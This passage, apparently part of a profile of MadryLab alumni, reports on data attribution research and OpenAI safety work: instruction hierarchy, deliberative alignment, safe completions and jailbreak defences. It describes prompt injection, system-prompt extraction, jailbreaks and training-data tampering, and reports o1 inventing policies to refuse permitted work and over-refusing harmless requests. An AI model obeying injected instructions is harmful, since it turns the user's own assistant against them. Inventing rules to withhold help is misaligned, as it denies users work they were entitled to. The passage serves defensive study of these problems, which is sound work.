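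The calculation goes backwards through training, from the last step to the first, to compute how each step contributed to the final output. It needs the network's state at every step, but saving every state takes too much space for a large model. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. With 1,024 training steps split into 32 segments, it needs roughly 64 saved states and about three times the computation of ordinary training. Standard training also often responds so erratically to small changes that the metagradients are infinite or useless, so whoever trains the model first has to find a smoother version of the procedure.

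Researchers can use metagradients to improve a training set by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples that help. In DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with text, this produced twice the improvement of the previous leader. The group also used metagradients to tamper with training data, which cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

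Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used the same algorithm for data attribution in *MAGIC*. They removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.96, versus 0.25 for existing methods. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on instructions and answers, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

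The comparison is a little unfair to TRAK. MAGIC predicts the outcome for one specific network, with its starting weights and data order fixed, while TRAK estimates an average over many training runs. MAGIC also becomes less accurate when more of the data is removed, such as 20%, because its straight-line approximation fits large changes less well.

MAGIC needs about as much compute as three to five training runs for each output it explains. For a single CIFAR-10 image, that takes 15 minutes on one chip, and TRAK takes 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK's running time barely rises with more images, so it becomes faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 images. For all 10,000 test images, MAGIC would take more than 100 days on one chip, longer than the original datamodels took.

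Engstrom and Ilyas also worked on *DataMIL* (2025), which uses datamodels to choose demonstrations for robots that learn by imitation. Robots trained on these demonstrations performed better than robots trained on those chosen by several leading methods, in simulation and in the real world. Metagradients reduced the compute needed to estimate the datamodels, but the process still took several times as much compute as training on all the data.

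### Data attribution outside the lab

Other groups mostly apply data attribution to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method for tracing undesirable behaviour to the training examples that caused it. The method uses gradients of the model's internal representations, on the grounds that one example's effect is spread so thinly over billions of weights that it is hard to tell from noise. This problem also affects TRAK, which relies on gradients of the weights.

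*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one copy of the model towards the output in question and another copy away from it, then looks for the training examples on which the two copies differ most. The results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch, a comparison MadryLab also uses to check its methods.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing data attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding where a model learned a fact. The researchers are mainly at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon, where Ilyas now teaches. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. The ranking also depended on how the researchers designed each test, so a good score on one benchmark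 is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

One simple technique is to search the training data for text that resembles the prompt or the answer. *DataDignity* (2026) tested this on nine language models. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the search worked well when the prompts were plainly worded, but could fail badly when they were indirect or contained noise. A scoring model trained for the task did better on both models in every condition. Even a perfect search of this kind measures something different from a datamodel, because the language model might have given the same answer without being trained on the document that the search finds.

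These papers are stronger evidence that work on the problem has spread than that the lab's tools have, because three of the four propose or favour methods of their own. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), a comparison funded by a Viennese science foundation, is more directly connected to the lab because it cites MAGIC. It warns that any single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's data.

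The main objection to the lab's approach is that its accurate methods are too expensive for the models people most want to understand, while its cheaper ones are unreliable. If a language model cost $10 million to train, explaining one of its answers with MAGIC would cost $30 million to $50 million. The best reply is that developers often want to understand fine-tuning, the much shorter training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The Gemma-2B result suggests that near-exact attribution is possible there, at least for small models. For the rest of the training data, developers could use a cheaper method to find examples that may cause a behaviour, then retrain a smaller model without them to see whether the behaviour goes away.

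## What have alumni done on language models and AI safety?

The alumni's best-documented safety work since leaving the lab is at OpenAI. Kai Xiao and Saachi Jain helped develop three methods there for training language models to follow rules, and OpenAI has used all three in its products. Like MadryLab's research, these methods deal with attackers, but they use neither PGD nor data attribution. Eric Wong's work at the University of Pennsylvania on defending language models against attack is technically closer to the lab's.

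### Which instructions to obey

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system message. The model also reads what users type and outside text such as emails and web pages. If it treats all this text alike, it is vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection. For example, a stranger can email someone's AI assistant an order to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant may obey.

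Xiao was one of three equal first authors of a paper by Wallace and colleagues that compared such a model to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. The paper's instruction hierarchy ranks the system message above the user and the user above outside text. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should agree to speak Spanish, but not to sell a car for $1.

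The group generated training examples of both kinds. For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't sensibly continue. A second language model, which they had rewarded for confusing the first, wrote some of the conflicting instructions.

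They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved the most, by 63%. The training data contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, yet resistance to those also rose by more than 30%. Just describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests resembled attacks.

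The paper cites no work from MadryLab. Its focus on attacks probably came more from Eric Wallace, who in 2019 published research on attacking language models and commented on the lab's non-robust features paper.

OpenAI then trained o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, to follow a version of the hierarchy. In its o1 safety report, OpenAI (2024) described a test in which the model is a maths tutor, the system message forbids it to give away answers, and the user tries to trick it into revealing them. The older GPT-4o passed 33% of the time and o1 passed 95%. When a user's instruction contradicted the system message without any trickery, the pass rate rose less, from 68% to 78%. o1 did worse than GPT-4o on one test, which involved keeping a phrase secret from developers.

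Xiao's 2026 project used the "more explicit adversarial training" that Wallace and colleagues had named as a next step. Guo and colleagues generated new attacks against GPT-5-Mini while they trained it, which is how adversarial training works on images. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the new dataset also adds a separate rank for developers and uses simple scripts to grade answers, because the language models that graded the 2024 version made mistakes.

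Other researchers have extended the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises a model more for more serious violations. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to make training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions, using programs to produce the answer to each.

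### Reasoning about written rules

Jain is the fourth of 15 authors on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. Companies had already been using written safety rules to decide which example answers were good, but the model saw only the examples and had to infer the rules. With deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives the procedure:

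1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Use another model, which can also see the rules, to filter out bad responses.
4. Delete the rules from the requests and train the model on what remains, so that it has to recall the rules from memory.
5. Improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model that knows the rules scores each answer and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

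Nobody has to write example answers by hand, so the method is relatively cheap to extend to new rules.

The o1 models were much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. On StrongReject, a public set of jailbreaks, OpenAI measured how safely each model responded to the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. GPT-4o scored 0.22, o1 scored 0.72, and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, scored 0.84. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, o1 was slightly more willing to answer than GPT-4o, so it wasn't just refusing more. But the models differ in many ways, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

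A model that reasons about rules can also make them up. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 responses and their reasoning. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them, and in about half of those the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model refused to write a study plan for a user's university application because it reasoned that doing so would be cheating. Invented policies are rare, and it isn't clear that deliberative alignment causes them, but they seem a natural way for the method to go wrong.

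The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* called the research a straightforward extension of existing technology with good results, and concluded that people should think harder about the rules themselves. That seems right, because a model that follows its rules more closely will do so even when the rules are bad.

The method also depends on having a model that reasons well. *STAIR* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce it with open reasoning models, most of them small, and found that most of the models could not resist even simple harmful requests before the training. It proposes another method that works with ordinary models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, the model before this training.

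### Judging the answer instead of the request

Jain is the last of seven authors on *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the follow-up to deliberative alignment. In machine learning, the last position usually goes to the senior researcher. The paper begins with a weakness in models that learn only whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, and it gave full details. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it refused, even though the details that make the answer dangerous are the same in both cases.

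Safe-completion training therefore scores the answer. During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation with safer alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance, but not an answer that would make a theft noticeably easier. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

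The group compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People then rated the answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Answers rated safe | How often people found it more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
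| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The better evidence for the method comes from the matched test models, and it suggests a small gain in safety and a large one in helpfulness. The remaining failures were also milder, with a third fewer answers that people rated clearly unsafe.

In the automated evaluation, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model could gain a full point just by adding advice to its refusals. The test model with safe completions also did slightly worse on safety when users made malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

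They also tested 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, some of them harmless. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3's. The matched models were equally safe on these prompts, so at least part of GPT-5's advantage may come from other improvements.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, describes a similar idea, which is to adjust a model's internal activity as it answers so that it still refuses but does so more constructively. Like the instruction hierarchy paper, the safe-completions paper cites nothing from MadryLab, but it does cite a survey of language models' opinions that Shibani Santurkar led at Stanford after leaving the lab.

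### Credits at OpenAI

OpenAI has published much less about what Tsipras, Santurkar and Hadi Salman do there. Its contributions page for o1 lists all three alphabetically among nearly 50 "core contributors" to the reasoning research, without describing what they worked on. The page also lists Xiao and Jain among the eight safety leads, and Mądry under leadership for both research and safety.

The lists for later models are even less informative. OpenAI (2025) credits Tsipras, Santurkar, Salman and Jain on o3 and o4-mini in an alphabetical list of hundreds of people, without giving their roles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) lists the same four and Xiao, also without roles. The lists show that these alumni contributed to the models, but not how much, or whether the models used anything from the lab.

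The GPT-5 list also includes Kristian Georgiev, Alex Makelov and Joshua Vendrow, who all co-wrote papers with Mądry at MIT, and Logan Engstrom, whom MIT still listed as a graduate student four months later. Engstrom may have been an intern, or MIT's directory may have been out of date. The lab's presence at OpenAI therefore extends somewhat beyond its best-known alumni.

Salman reports working on "advancing the frontier of large language models", which sounds like making models more capable rather than safer.

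### Measuring language models at Stanford

Before joining OpenAI, Santurkar and Tsipras both worked on language models with the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. Santurkar was first author of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), written with Durmus and colleagues. They gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, and compared the models' answers with those of different groups of people.

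The comparison covers the spread of opinion as well as the most common answer. If 60% of a group approve of a policy, a model that represents the group well should favour approval about 60% of the time. Models that companies had tuned using human feedback did badly at this. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, and its answers amounted to an approval rating of more than 99% for Joe Biden. Tuning a model to give answers that people like can therefore erase disagreement among them. The survey has little in common with the lab's research on attacks, but it shares the lab's habit of looking closely at what a model has learned from people and data.

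Tsipras wrote *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) with dozens of others, so it is hard to tell from the byline how much he contributed. HELM tests language models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions in a particular subject, and takes up to seven kinds of measurement on each, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. One of the seven is robustness to small changes in the text, a subject Tsipras knew well from MIT.

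His role is much clearer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), where he is joint first author. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. But it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the task on the spot or seen something like it in training. The researchers avoided this problem by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on simple mathematical functions.

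Each prompt gave some inputs and outputs of a function and then a new input. If the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the output for 5 should be 15. On linear functions it had never seen, the transformer did about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one for this problem. Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on harder functions, including decision trees and small neural networks, and the transformers matched or beat methods designed for each type. The lab had often used simple artificial problems in a similar way to isolate one cause, but the approach is common and the subject was new for Tsipras.

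### Defending against jailbreaks

Wong's work has the clearest technical link to the lab. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that many automatically generated jailbreaks stop working when a few characters are changed. Their defence makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response consistent with the majority. If a jailbreak has an independent 20% chance of working on each altered copy, its chance of working on more than half of ten copies is about 0.6%.

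SmoothLLM did better than earlier defences against four kinds of jailbreak, and it works with any language model. It also remained effective against a version of one attack adapted to get around it. However, the altered prompts make the model's ordinary answers slightly worse, and running ten copies takes about ten times as much computation. The defence is probably weaker against jailbreaks in plain language, because models can still read them with a few typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a later version that rewords prompts while keeping their meaning.

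The survey *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) traces SmoothLLM to randomized smoothing, an older defence for image classifiers that combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Wong had worked on smoothing at MIT. Jain lists a 2022 paper that used it to protect image classifiers from attacks on one patch of a picture, with Salman, Jain and Wong as equal first authors and Mądry last. But Wong could equally have learned the idea at Carnegie Mellon, where his doctoral adviser, Zico Kolter, had helped develop it.

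Wong is also the last of 12 authors of *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks and defences. It archives the prompts used in attacks so that others can repeat the tests, and it accepts adaptive attacks. It measures every entry in the same way and ranks the results on a leaderboard. Several of its authors had built RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, and another, Florian Tramèr, had written with Mądry about testing defences with adaptive attacks. The benchmark thus applies to language models a standard of testing that MadryLab and many other researchers helped establish for images. Wong has also co-written research on jailbreak attacks, which defenders use to test their models.

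OpenAI cited JailbreakBench in its o1 safety report, though it used other tests to measure the model. Larger organisations now run similar benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, notes that models with safety training are still vulnerable to jailbreaks. It focuses largely on ensuring that differences between scores come from the models rather than from how testers ran the test.

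### Choosing training data

Ludwig Schmidt, who co-wrote papers with the lab but did not train there, has moved from robustness to data. *DataComp* (2023), a large collaboration that included Schmidt, is a competition in which entrants choose the training data and use fixed code to train a model. Many other machine-learning competitions fix the data and let entrants change the model. *DataComp* entrants can select from a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images or bring their own data, and the organisers test the resulting models on 38 tasks.

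The best dataset the organisers built themselves produced a model with 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. The model scored 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP, a model of the same type, with the same training procedure and amount of computation. Since only the data differed, this is strong evidence that choosing data carefully can improve a model substantially. Schmidt is also the last author of *OpenThoughts* (2025), about choosing data to train reasoning models.

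Both DataComp and MadryLab's work on datamodels examine which training examples make a model better. DataComp compares the results of many selections of examples, while the lab tries to calculate each example's effect. At least some of the influence here went from Schmidt to the lab, since Engstrom and Ilyas tested their metagradients on DataComp's smallest competition.

### What they have written about AI risk

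Some alumni publications directly discuss the risks of more capable AI. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues, including Xiao, wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. They left open whether language models could become robust enough to act on their own when the stakes are high.

When OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, it warned that the possible harm from misuse or misalignment "increases dramatically" as models gain intelligence and autonomy. Jain co-wrote the research, but the warning comes from a company announcement and may not reflect Jain's own view. Jain's own homepage lists deception by models and the safety of AI agents among the safety training team's subjects. Both subjects matter for the risk that capable systems will act against their developers' wishes.

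Santurkar describes a broader aim of building machine-learning tools that "perform reliably in the real world" and understanding the consequences when they don't. The lab's students described their work at MIT in similar terms, and the aim applies equally to image classifiers and much more powerful systems.
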